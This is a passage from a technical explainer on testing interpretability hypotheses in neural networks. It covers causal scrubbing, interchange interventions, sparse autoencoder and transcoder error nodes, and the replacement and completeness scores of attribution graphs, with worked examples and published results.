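The mapping only pairs nodes. Researchers can claim that a head represents "greater than 3" without knowing which vector stands for "yes".

Take a small network, adapted from Redwood's own illustration, that receives three numbers and should answer "yes" if the first or the second is greater than 3. Parts A, B and C each read all three numbers, and part D combines their outputs. In the hypothesis graph, A holds whether the first number is greater than 3, B holds the same for the second number, and D holds whether at least one of these is true. The hypothesis graph has no node for C. One run of the algorithm works backwards from the output:

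1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). The right answer is "yes", and the researchers will score the network against it.
2. Under the hypothesis, D's value for this input is "yes". Draw another input with the same value at D, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For (8, 0, 4), A's value is "yes" and B's is "no". Draw an input that agrees about A, such as (6, 1, 9), and one that agrees about B, such as (2, 3, 5).
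4. Under the hypothesis, A depends only on the first number. Keep the 6, take the other two numbers from a random input, and run A on, say, (6, 4, 8). In the same way, keep the 3 for B and run it on (9, 3, 1).
5. Run C on any random input.
6. Feed the three outputs into D and let the network finish.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "yes", although no part of it has processed the reference input. The researchers repeat this for many reference inputs and average the results.

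Leaving C out of the hypothesis graph amounts to claiming that C carries no relevant information about the input. The algorithm therefore gives C the value it takes on a random input, which is the resampling ablation described in earlier sections. When several omitted parts feed the same node, they all take their values from the same random input, so that the result doesn't depend on whether an attention layer is drawn as one node or as one node per head.

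Researchers can also test which inputs a part uses without knowing what it computes. Suppose they believe that A uses only the first number. They can use the first number as A's value in the hypothesis graph. The algorithm may then replace A's output only with its output on inputs that have the same first number, while the second and third numbers vary at random. If the network performs as well as before, that is evidence that A ignores the second and third numbers.

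The largest possible box is the whole network. A hypothesis in which everything matters permits no swaps, so it passes the test perfectly but explains nothing. Redwood's researchers suggest starting from a broad hypothesis like this and making it more specific step by step, measuring how much performance drops with each new claim.

### Loss recovered on a bracket checker

To measure that cost, Redwood uses the loss. For a classifier with two possible answers, the loss on one input is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. It is close to 0 for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. *Loss recovered* puts the average loss on a scale:

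loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − model loss)

The scrubbed loss is the loss after all the swaps, and the model loss is that of the intact model. The researchers compute the shuffled loss by assigning the intact model's outputs to inputs at random. A score of 100 per cent means that the swaps did not increase the average loss.

One of Redwood's test cases was a transformer with three layers and two heads per layer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It correctly classified 99.99 per cent of the random test strings, with a loss of 0.0003, compared with a shuffled loss of 4.30.

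You can check whether a string of brackets is balanced by scanning it from right to left, adding 1 at each closing bracket and subtracting 1 at each opening bracket. The string is balanced if the total never goes below 0 and ends at 0. The researchers thought the network does something similar, with two heads (call them the counting heads) checking that the string has equally many brackets of each kind, and a third (the depth head) checking that the total never goes below 0.

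The first version of the hypothesis recovered 88 per cent of the loss. It treated "(())" and "))((" as equivalent for the counting heads, since both have two brackets of each kind. But the counting heads also respond to whether the string starts with an opening bracket, and on "))((" they signal "unbalanced". Adding this condition to the description of their role raised the score to 93 per cent. Readers could not have told from the 88 per cent score alone that the first description was too coarse.

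The researchers then made their hypothesis more detailed. They claimed that the counting heads get their information from two sources at the first bracket, the bracket itself and a first-layer head that computes the proportion of opening brackets. They also claimed that the depth head reads a separate check from each position in the string. Each claim permits more swaps. With both, a single run can combine pieces of 51 different strings.

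| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles of the three heads, first version | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Roles of the three heads, corrected | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Corrected roles, plus the counting heads' inputs | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Corrected roles, plus the depth head's inputs | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Corrected roles, plus both sets of inputs | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
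| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |

The last row is a baseline rather than a hypothesis. It describes a program that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26 per cent, the share of balanced strings in the data. Its loss is −(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573. The most detailed hypothesis, at 72 per cent recovered, leaves the network with a higher loss than this program.

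Redwood's researchers acknowledged this in a comment on their results and wrote that they should have included the comparison. They still consider the explanation meaningful, because the network is extremely confident and its errors therefore add a lot to the loss. Shuffled outputs are wrong 39 per cent of the time, so a loss of 4.30 is about 11 per error, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 1 in 60,000. A few errors of that size outweigh many right answers. The researchers expect that the scrubbed network would easily beat the constant guess if its confidence were rescaled first. Its accuracy of 82 per cent, against 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced", supports this expectation. Even so, a score of 72 per cent on this scale does not mean that the account explains 72 per cent of how the network works.

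The bracket checker also shows how a hypothesis graph can represent a remainder. The researchers wrote a formula that predicts the first-layer head's output vector from the proportion of opening brackets. They split the actual output into this prediction and a remainder, made no claim about the remainder, and let the algorithm replace it at random. The scrubbed loss was 0.53, compared with 0.55 before the split, so the remainder seems to matter little for this route through the network.

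Redwood also applied the method to the induction heads of a language model with two attention layers. The simplest hypothesis was the familiar two-step description of induction, in which an induction head's keys come from a previous-token head and its queries and values come straight from the words. It recovered only 35 per cent of the loss, so it omits much of what this model does. After the researchers added several routes, including one that lets the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, the score rose to 86 per cent.

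### How a false hypothesis can pass

Because loss recovered is an average, errors can cancel out. Take a network that should add up a list of numbers whose last entry is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and suppose that its answer is always 2 too high. Its average error is 2. A false hypothesis leaves out the last entry, so the algorithm replaces that entry at random:

- Half of the replacements are identical to the original, and the error stays at 2.
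- A quarter change +1 to −1. The network's answer falls by 2 and is now correct, so the error is 0.
- A quarter change −1 to +1, and the error rises to 4.

The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 per cent of the loss. This can only happen when the network makes errors that a swap might correct. Researchers can detect it by checking the loss on individual inputs, as Redwood's team later began to do.

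Redwood Research describes a related failure that also affects faithfulness scores. Leaving out parts that work against the right answer, such as GPT-2 small's negative name movers, improves the score, which can hide how much other omissions worsen it.

Another objection is that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between hypotheses that describe the same function. If researchers label a node "sorts the list", the test gives the same result whether the network uses merge sort or quicksort, because both return the same list. The test also cannot separate two features that always occur together in the dataset, so running it on the original prompts would not have exposed the tagging head's wrong label in the invented circuit of Ana and Ben.

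Redwood's researchers accept these limits. They treat an explanation as a provisional argument that a better one can overturn, and they propose letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever it changes the result most. An adversary who added the harmful parts back would expose the omission. The method tests whether a hypothesis is accurate but not how specific it is, so finding out whether the network uses merge sort or quicksort requires splitting the node into smaller ones and testing those.

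They are less sure what an intermediate score means. A few months after publication, one of the authors said they had made a substantial mistake in thinking they could interpret the loss-recovered score. The author could not say whether an explanation that scores 50 per cent is mostly right or basically wrong, and proposed judging explanations by their use in another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

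### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. Researchers can also make swaps that should change the answer, and check whether it changes as predicted. This is the usual test in *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system. Roughly, the algorithm correctly describes a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

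Suppose a network adds three numbers, X + Y + Z, and researchers think that it first computes P = X + Y. They run it on two inputs:

- base: 4 + 2 + 8, where P = 6 and the answer is 14
- source: 3 + 6 + 7, where P = 9 and the answer is 16

They then run the base input again but replace the activations they believe hold P with those from the source. This is an *interchange intervention*. If they are right, the network should output 9 + 8 = 17, which is not the answer to either original sum. If the copied activations hold only X, it should output 3 + 2 + 8 = 13, and if they hold the finished total, it should output 16. One swap can distinguish between several hypotheses. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network outputs the answer the algorithm predicts.

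The procedure set out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) is to state an algorithm, search for an alignment between its variables and parts of the network, and verify the alignment by experiment. The paper concluded that a language model trained to judge logical relations between sentences partially followed the proposed algorithm, whereas weaker models did not. The search is the difficult step. Researchers who test the wrong alignments can miss a structure that the network has, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out.

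*Distributed alignment search* automates this step. It looks for a variable in a set of directions within a layer, not in particular neurons. It rotates the layer's coordinates, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between inputs, and trains the rotation so that the network gives the answers the hypothesis predicts as often as possible.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied this search to a GPT-2 small model they had trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately, but at layer 11 they could find only the total. In between, the hypothesis that the model had already added the first two numbers was more accurate than the corresponding hypothesis for either of the other pairs, probably because the model reads from left to right. But none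 of these hypotheses held for all swaps. The only hypothesis that was perfectly accurate at every layer was that the layer contains whatever determines the final answer, which doesn't explain how the model computes that answer.

### Limiting a hypothesis to the inputs where it holds

A hypothesis that predicts 70 per cent of swaps correctly could be mostly right or seriously misleading. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the network may be in different states for different inputs. At a middle layer, for example, it might already have added X and Y for some sums but not for others. Any single hypothesis about all inputs will then be partly wrong.

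Earlier work had looked for the largest set of inputs on which a hypothesis holds perfectly, but one failed swap is enough to spoil such a set. Pîslar and colleagues relax this in two ways. They accept a set if the share of successful swaps within it reaches a chosen threshold, and they let several hypotheses divide the inputs among them:

1. For each hypothesis, test the swaps between every pair of inputs, in both directions. The addition task has 1,000 possible inputs.
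2. Rank the inputs by how many of their swaps succeed, then add them to a set one by one for as long as the set's accuracy stays at or above the threshold.
3. Assign the largest such set to its hypothesis, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
4. Leave any remaining inputs to the unopened box, which makes no claim about intermediate steps.

The result is a partial account with an explicit boundary, scored on faithfulness and strength. *Faithfulness* here means interchange intervention accuracy, which differs from the faithfulness of an ablated circuit. *Strength* is the share of inputs covered by a hypothesis that specifies intermediate steps. Researchers can always raise faithfulness by leaving intermediate steps unspecified for more inputs, but this lowers strength.

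Pîslar and colleagues also tested a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". There are 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, with a threshold of 100 per cent, each single hypothesis they compared covered no more than half of the inputs. One combined pair of hypotheses covered 75 per cent, with some inputs in a state where the model had applied X's own negation and the others in a state where it had not. Another pair covered 88 per cent. At a threshold of 80 per cent, every hypothesis, single or combined, covered all the inputs. Combining hypotheses also helped on the addition task at thresholds of 90 per cent and above, but made no difference at 80 per cent.

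The coverage figure therefore means little without the threshold. Full coverage at an 80 per cent threshold allows one swap in five to fail, while 88 per cent coverage at a 100 per cent threshold identifies exactly which 12 per cent of inputs lack an explanation. However, the method assigns inputs to hypotheses according to which swaps succeeded, so the boundary between the sets is unexplained until somebody finds out why the model would treat their inputs differently.

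### The objection from flexible mappings

Distributed alignment search trains a rotation to make the swaps succeed, so success might reflect the training rather than the network. A rotation is a fairly limited mapping, and using one assumes that networks encode information linearly, as directions. Causal abstraction as a theory doesn't require this assumption. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the mapping can be any invertible function.

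They prove that almost any algorithm then counts as an abstraction of almost any network that solves the same task. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
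- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The addition example shows roughly how this works. Each layer's activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can act as a lookup table. When a researcher inserts the supposed P from 3 + 6 + 7 into the run on 4 + 2 + 8, the mapping can turn the combination into any activation that makes the network answer 17. The swap succeeds even if the network never adds the first two numbers separately.

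Sutter and colleagues then trained such mappings, using small invertible networks. One experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a version of the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver's name came first or second at the start of the sentence. With a flexible mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The researchers could also align the algorithm, though less accurately, with the smallest trained models, which fail at the task too.

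In another experiment, a small network had to compare two pairs of inputs and decide whether both pairs matched or both differed. With rotations, the intermediate comparisons were easy to find in the early layers and hard to find in the third, as earlier work had also reported. With flexible mappings, this difference between layers disappeared. Where a network appears to store a variable can therefore depend on the kind of mapping researchers allow.

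The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but Sutter and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that anyone can learn the mapping from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new inputs. They describe the mapping in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting. Consistent with this, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, even with a flexible mapping, for an algorithm that copies the first input and uses it later. They attribute this to a mapping that was too small. However, they measured accuracy on examples held out from training, so the mappings that succeeded on random models had not merely memorised their training examples.

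One response is to allow only rotations, to which the theorem does not apply. In the 410-million-parameter model, rotations came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as expected if the test detects something the model has learned. But there is growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a test restricted to rotations could miss those. An unrestricted test can find structure anywhere, and no agreed principle determines how much flexibility to allow. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma.

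Researchers faced the same problem with probes, small classifiers trained to read a concept from a network's activations. Their proposals included checking how much a probe can memorise and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but they never settled on one. A useful minimum check for interchange interventions is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. High accuracy on the trained network is evidence for the algorithm only if the same kind of mapping does clearly worse on the untrained one.

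## Error nodes: representing what learned features miss

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions test a hypothesis that researchers have already specified. But for most behaviours, researchers don't know in advance which internal values to test. They can instead train a second network to break a model's activations into features, without telling it what to look for, and then search for circuits among those features. The features never reproduce the activations exactly, and error nodes let researchers measure the difference.

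### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature strengths, almost all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results. Training adjusts both parts so that the sum is close to the original vector while only a few features are active. After training, researchers work out what a feature represents, usually by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

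Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here each f is a feature's strength, each v is its direction, b is a constant vector and ε is the error. The terms other than ε add up to the reconstruction, so the activation equals the reconstruction plus the error. This holds exactly for every input because ε is defined as the activation minus the reconstruction. In the invented circuit about Ana and Ben, the error was the remainder, (0, 0, 0.5).

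Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions. The error, which researchers sometimes call "dark matter", still accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance.

A *transcoder* has the same two steps as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. The transcoder's error is the layer's real output minus the prediction. To connect SAE features before and after an MLP layer, researchers have to go through the layer's neurons and their nonlinear functions. A transcoder can replace those neurons, so researchers can calculate how strongly one feature drives a later one by multiplying the first feature's output direction by the later feature's input weights.

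Transcoders do not appear to make larger errors than SAEs, even though predicting an output seems harder than copying it. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained both with identical architectures at three depths of an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], separately for its image and text streams. In all six comparisons, the transcoders reconstructed the outputs about as well as the SAEs or slightly better, with the same number of active features.

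### Errors as nodes in a circuit

Marks and colleagues trained separate SAEs on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream, and treated every feature and every error, at every token position, as a possible node. The task was to choose the right verb form, such as "does" rather than "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". They paired each sentence with a version whose subject was switched between singular and plural ("The athletes that…"). They then estimated each node's effect on the model's preference between the verbs by averaging gradients over ten points between the two inputs, much as EAP-IG does. The circuit included any feature or error whose estimated effect was above a threshold.

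With fewer than 100 nodes, these circuits recovered most of the model's performance, while circuits of individual neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half. But the comparison favours the feature circuits, because an error node is an entire vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore ran the feature circuits again without error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP output errors did limited damage, but removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance any circuit could reach. A likely reason is that the residual stream carries the results of all earlier layers, so its error includes whatever the features miss from any of them.

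The error nodes are not enough for the task by themselves either. When the researchers ablated just a few nodes of a feature circuit, the model could no longer choose the verb, even with every error node left in place. So the model needs both the information in the features and something in the residual-stream errors. The experiment does not show what the errors contribute. They might carry information about the subject's number, or they might only keep the activations within the range that later layers can process.

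Such a circuit also has a gap where nodes below a chosen threshold are left out. To get a graph small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained for sentences like the one about the athlete. The labels suggest a sensible procedure in which some features detect the subject's number, others detect where the clause about the managers begins, and the model carries the number past that clause to the verb. However, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.21, so much of what the model does on these sentences happens in nodes that the researchers left out.

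### What the error contains

If an SAE lacks a feature for some concept, a larger SAE might learn it. For example, if a model represents "red" as a direction and the SAE has no feature for it, the error will contain that direction at about the strength it has in the activation, so a fixed linear function of the activation can predict this part of the error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of the error such functions can predict. They fitted linear functions on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and evaluated the predictions on the rest.

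The predictions explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. Linear functions usually explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's squared length, though less in the first and last few layers. Error size was also predictable from one SAE to another, because large SAEs did worst on the same tokens as small ones.

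Suppose an SAE leaves 20 per cent of the variance unexplained and half of that is linearly predictable. Missing features could then account for up to about 10 per cent of the variance. Engels and colleagues call the other 10 per cent *nonlinear error*. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active features was fixed. If this trend continues, adding features will shrink only the linear part.

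Engels and colleagues looked for missing features more directly by training new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part had a higher reconstruction loss than the one for the linear part, and its features were harder to interpret. This is consistent with the nonlinear part containing few undiscovered features, but it might still contain structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot express, such as the multidimensional circles that earlier research found models use to represent some concepts. Badly chosen feature strengths seem to explain little of the nonlinear error, which fell only slightly when the researchers optimised the strengths separately for each activation. It fell further when they used the SAE outputs of earlier layers to help predict it.

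The nonlinear part of the error affects the model's predictions. When the researchers removed parts of the error during a run, prediction loss rose roughly in proportion to the size of the part removed. It is less clear whether SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size. Engels and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which SAE errors raised the loss more than random vectors of the same length. In follow-up work, this difference disappeared when the random vector pointed along the difference between two real activations. The original result therefore probably reflects how little a model reacts to arbitrary directions rather than a peculiarity of SAEs.

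### Building an attribution graph

The circuits of Marks and colleagues each cover a task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, instead presents *attribution graphs*, each of which covers a model's answer to one prompt. One graph traces how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote the first letter of each word to features that promote "DAG" as a whole.

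The features come from a *cross-layer transcoder*. In an ordinary transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer. In a cross-layer transcoder it can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers too. If x_ℓ is the residual stream that enters layer ℓ's features, then

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

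The matrix E_ℓ holds the input weights of the layer's features. JumpReLU produces the feature activations a_ℓ by setting each value below a learned threshold to zero and leaving higher values unchanged. The matrices D hold the output directions, ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output, and y_ℓ is the actual output. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and y_ℓ, summed over layers, plus a penalty for active features.

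Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features, 235 of them active on an average token, had an error of 21.7 per cent.

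The researchers built a *replacement model* by substituting the transcoder's predictions for all the MLP layers. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original had answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. The match is low partly because each layer's error changes the input to the next one and the errors accumulate.

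An attribution graph therefore uses a corrected copy, the *local replacement model*, which the researchers build for one prompt at a time:

1. Run the intact model on the prompt. Save its MLP outputs, its attention weights and the factors by which layer normalisation rescales the residual stream.
2. At every layer and token position, subtract the transcoder's prediction from the real MLP output. The difference is the error.
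3. Run the replacement model with this error added back at each place. Hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their saved values.

All activations and outputs now match the intact model's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only on the given input, because the errors are specific to that input. Suppose the error is (0, 0, 0.5) for "Cairo" and would be (0, 0, −0.5) for "Tunis". If a researcher changes the city from Cairo to Tunis but keeps the saved error, the copy receives a vector that is wrong by 1 along the third coordinate. Because the correction forces the match, the match is also no evidence that the copy and the intact model work the same way. Researchers have to perturb features in the intact model to test that.

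After the freezing in step 3, the thresholds of the features are the only nonlinear operations left. Attention heads copy fixed proportions of earlier vectors, and the residual stream adds them up. The influence of a source s on a target t is therefore a simple product,

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

in which a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) adds up all the routes from the source's output direction to the target's input weights, through the residual stream and the frozen heads. These products are the edges of the graph. A feature's total input, before the threshold, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph includes what heads copy but not why they attend where they do.

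The graph for "Egypt" as the answer to a question about Cairo might include these edges, with invented numbers:

- Feature F, which represents Cairo, gets 3 from the token "Cairo" and 2 from an error node. Its activation is 5.
- The logit of "Egypt" gets 7 from F (an activation of 5 times a weight of 1.4) and 3 from a different error node. The logit is 10.

The error nodes in this graph have outputs but no inputs. The missing vector affects later features, and because the researchers know it exactly, they can calculate each effect by multiplying the vector by the later feature's input weights. The nodes lack inputs because the researchers obtained the vector by subtraction and inserted it as a constant. In the intact model, earlier activations produced that vector through the MLP layer's neurons, but the transcoder has replaced those neurons and has no features for this part of their output.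 A researcher who traces the answer back from "Egypt" to the first error node has to stop there. She knows that the node contributed 3, but not which words in the prompt that contribution depends on.

### The completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure the gap in a graph. For both, they first normalize the edges by taking absolute values and dividing each by the total entering its target. In the example, the edges into "Egypt" then have weights of 0.7 from F and 0.3 from an error, and the edges into F have weights of 0.6 from the token and 0.4 from an error.

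The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them. If A is the table of normalised edges, the table of influences is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

because the nth power of A covers all paths with n edges. In the example, F has an influence of 0.7 on the output, the token has 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, F's error has 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the output's own error has 0.3.

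The *replacement score* is the share of influence from input tokens to output that passes through no error node. Since error nodes have no inputs, researchers can calculate it by comparing the influence of the tokens with that of the errors:

replacement = 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28 + 0.3) = 0.42

The *completeness score* looks at one step at a time. For each node, it takes the share of the node's inputs that comes from non-error nodes. It then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output, as Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define it. In the example, the share is 0.7 for the output and 0.6 for F. F's weight is its influence, 0.7. The output has no influence on itself, so it needs a weight by convention. The pruning code of Ameisen and colleagues weights output nodes by their probability. If the only output in this graph has a weight of 1, the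 average over the two nodes with inputs is

completeness = (1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.7) = 1.12 / 1.7 ≈ 0.66

The completeness score gives partial credit, counting F's inputs from the token in full even though other inputs to the output remain unexplained. The replacement score counts only complete paths, so it falls as paths get longer. If every node takes 80 per cent of its input from non-error nodes, a two-edge path retains 0.8² = 64 per cent and a four-edge path retains 0.8⁴ = 41 per cent. Because both scores use absolute values, neither distinguishes an error that supports the answer from one that works against it.

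Path length explains much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder with transcoders trained separately for each layer on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" (the answer is "telephone"). Completeness was similar, at 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for the per-layer ones. On a prompt about the capitals Zagreb and Copenhagen, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. The per-layer transcoders produced a chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder represented the whole chain with features in the first layer.

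The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. If the intact model amplifies "Copenhagen" layer by layer, a graph without those steps misrepresents the computation but still gets a higher replacement score. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

Error nodes can also make up almost all of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. The graph included features related to refusal near the end of the prompt, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They suggest that the transcoder reconstructs such text badly because it is so unlike ordinary prompts. If so, graphs will tend to be least informative about unusual inputs, including attempts to get around a model's safety training.

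### Scores in 2026

By 2026, researchers outside Anthropic could train cross-layer transcoders for openly available models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a software library for training them and reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The transcoders explained 70 to 80 per cent of the variance, leaving 20 to 30 per cent as reconstruction error.

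Zhuo and colleagues worked with a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. They compared four rules for deciding which features may be active. JumpReLU uses thresholds and a penalty, as in Anthropic's version. Per-Layer TopK keeps the 10 strongest features in each layer, and Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest across all layers. Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares one budget among all the tokens in a training batch and switches to fixed thresholds afterwards. All four had 32,768 features per layer, and the researchers scored them on the same 100 prompts, leaving out prompts with an easily predicted next token:

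| Rule | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even the best case, with a completeness score of 0.90, has a replacement score of 0.62, so about 38 per cent of the influence on the answer starts at error nodes. Reconstruction error also varies by layer. Under Per-Layer TopK, it was below 4 per cent in the last layer but above 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK moved some of the feature budget to those layers, but this reduced their errors by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

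JumpReLU has the largest reconstruction error in the table but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid error nodes. A better score can come from a bigger graph rather than better features, so scores are hard to interpret without the number of active features.

Scores from different studies are not directly comparable, because the models, the prompts and sometimes the definitions of the scores differ. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes the versions of the scores used by Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs. When a researcher selects part of a graph there, only features that she has put into groups count as explained. A low score can therefore mean that she has not finished grouping the features, even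 if the transcoder's errors are small.

### Neurons instead of learned features

Researchers could avoid reconstruction error by using the model's own neurons. An MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions (plus a constant in some models), so a graph that includes every neuron needs no error nodes. Most researchers had rejected this option because neurons are polysemantic and neuron circuits seemed to need far too many nodes, as in the comparison by Marks and colleagues.

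*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier comparisons used the wrong units. Many had treated each coordinate of an MLP layer's output as a neuron. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations between the layer's two matrices. On the verb task in Llama 3.1 8B, this made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits until the researchers also changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. Their method, RelP, treats every nonlinear operation as multiplication by the factor it applied on the given input, so it needs a single backward pass.

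With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. The SAE circuits compared were no smaller for the same performance, even though they could include error nodes. Arora and colleagues also traced a question that requires going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for the separate steps and could change the answer by steering them.

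Ameisen and colleagues found that when they set weakly active neurons to zero, the remaining ones did worse than transcoder features on all their measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, got the same result at first. They kept roughly the 50 most active neurons per layer in Gemma 3 4B, and both the reconstruction and the model's predictions were poor. They then trained one linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. The reconstruction error stayed well above that of transcoders, but the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence. The same pattern appeared in other models. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to make little difference to what a model predicts.

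With 10 to 100 active units, graphs made of neurons had lower replacement scores than those from Gemma Scope, a published family of transcoders, but not lower than those from transcoders that keep a fixed number of features. A graph that includes all neurons scores 1 by construction, though nobody would understand it. A high replacement score means that little of the influence comes from error nodes, but people may still be unable to say what the other nodes do.

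Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They called a feature a *neuron feature* if its input and output weights both point in nearly the same directions as those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6 to 37 per cent of features, depending on model size, but 58 to 83 per cent of feature activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

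The remaining features had a weaker connection to the model. When the researchers trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, few features appeared in both, and in most configurations the majority of those were neuron features. In the largest transcoders, with about a million features each, only 22,000 recurred. They also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP layer respond to small changes in their input, on a scale where 1 means the responses match in direction. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did its neuron features alone, while all the other features together scored about 0.05.

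The error node is an imperfect measure of what is missing, because a feature that improves the reconstruction makes the error node smaller even if the model computes nothing that corresponds to the feature. The graph then attributes to a labelled feature some influence that it would otherwise have attributed to an error node, and both scores can rise without anyone understanding more of the model.

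Transcoders still have advantages over neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the unit that best detected each one. The best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself for 75.6 per cent of the phrases, while the best neuron almost never was. When the model translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several unrelated meanings were active, while the transcoder had features specific to red, each combining two to four neurons. They are unsure how far the model itself represents such concepts. They mostly studied single-layer transcoders, and their comparison of responses covers only very small changes, so the results may not carry over to the cross-layer transcoders used for many attribution graphs.

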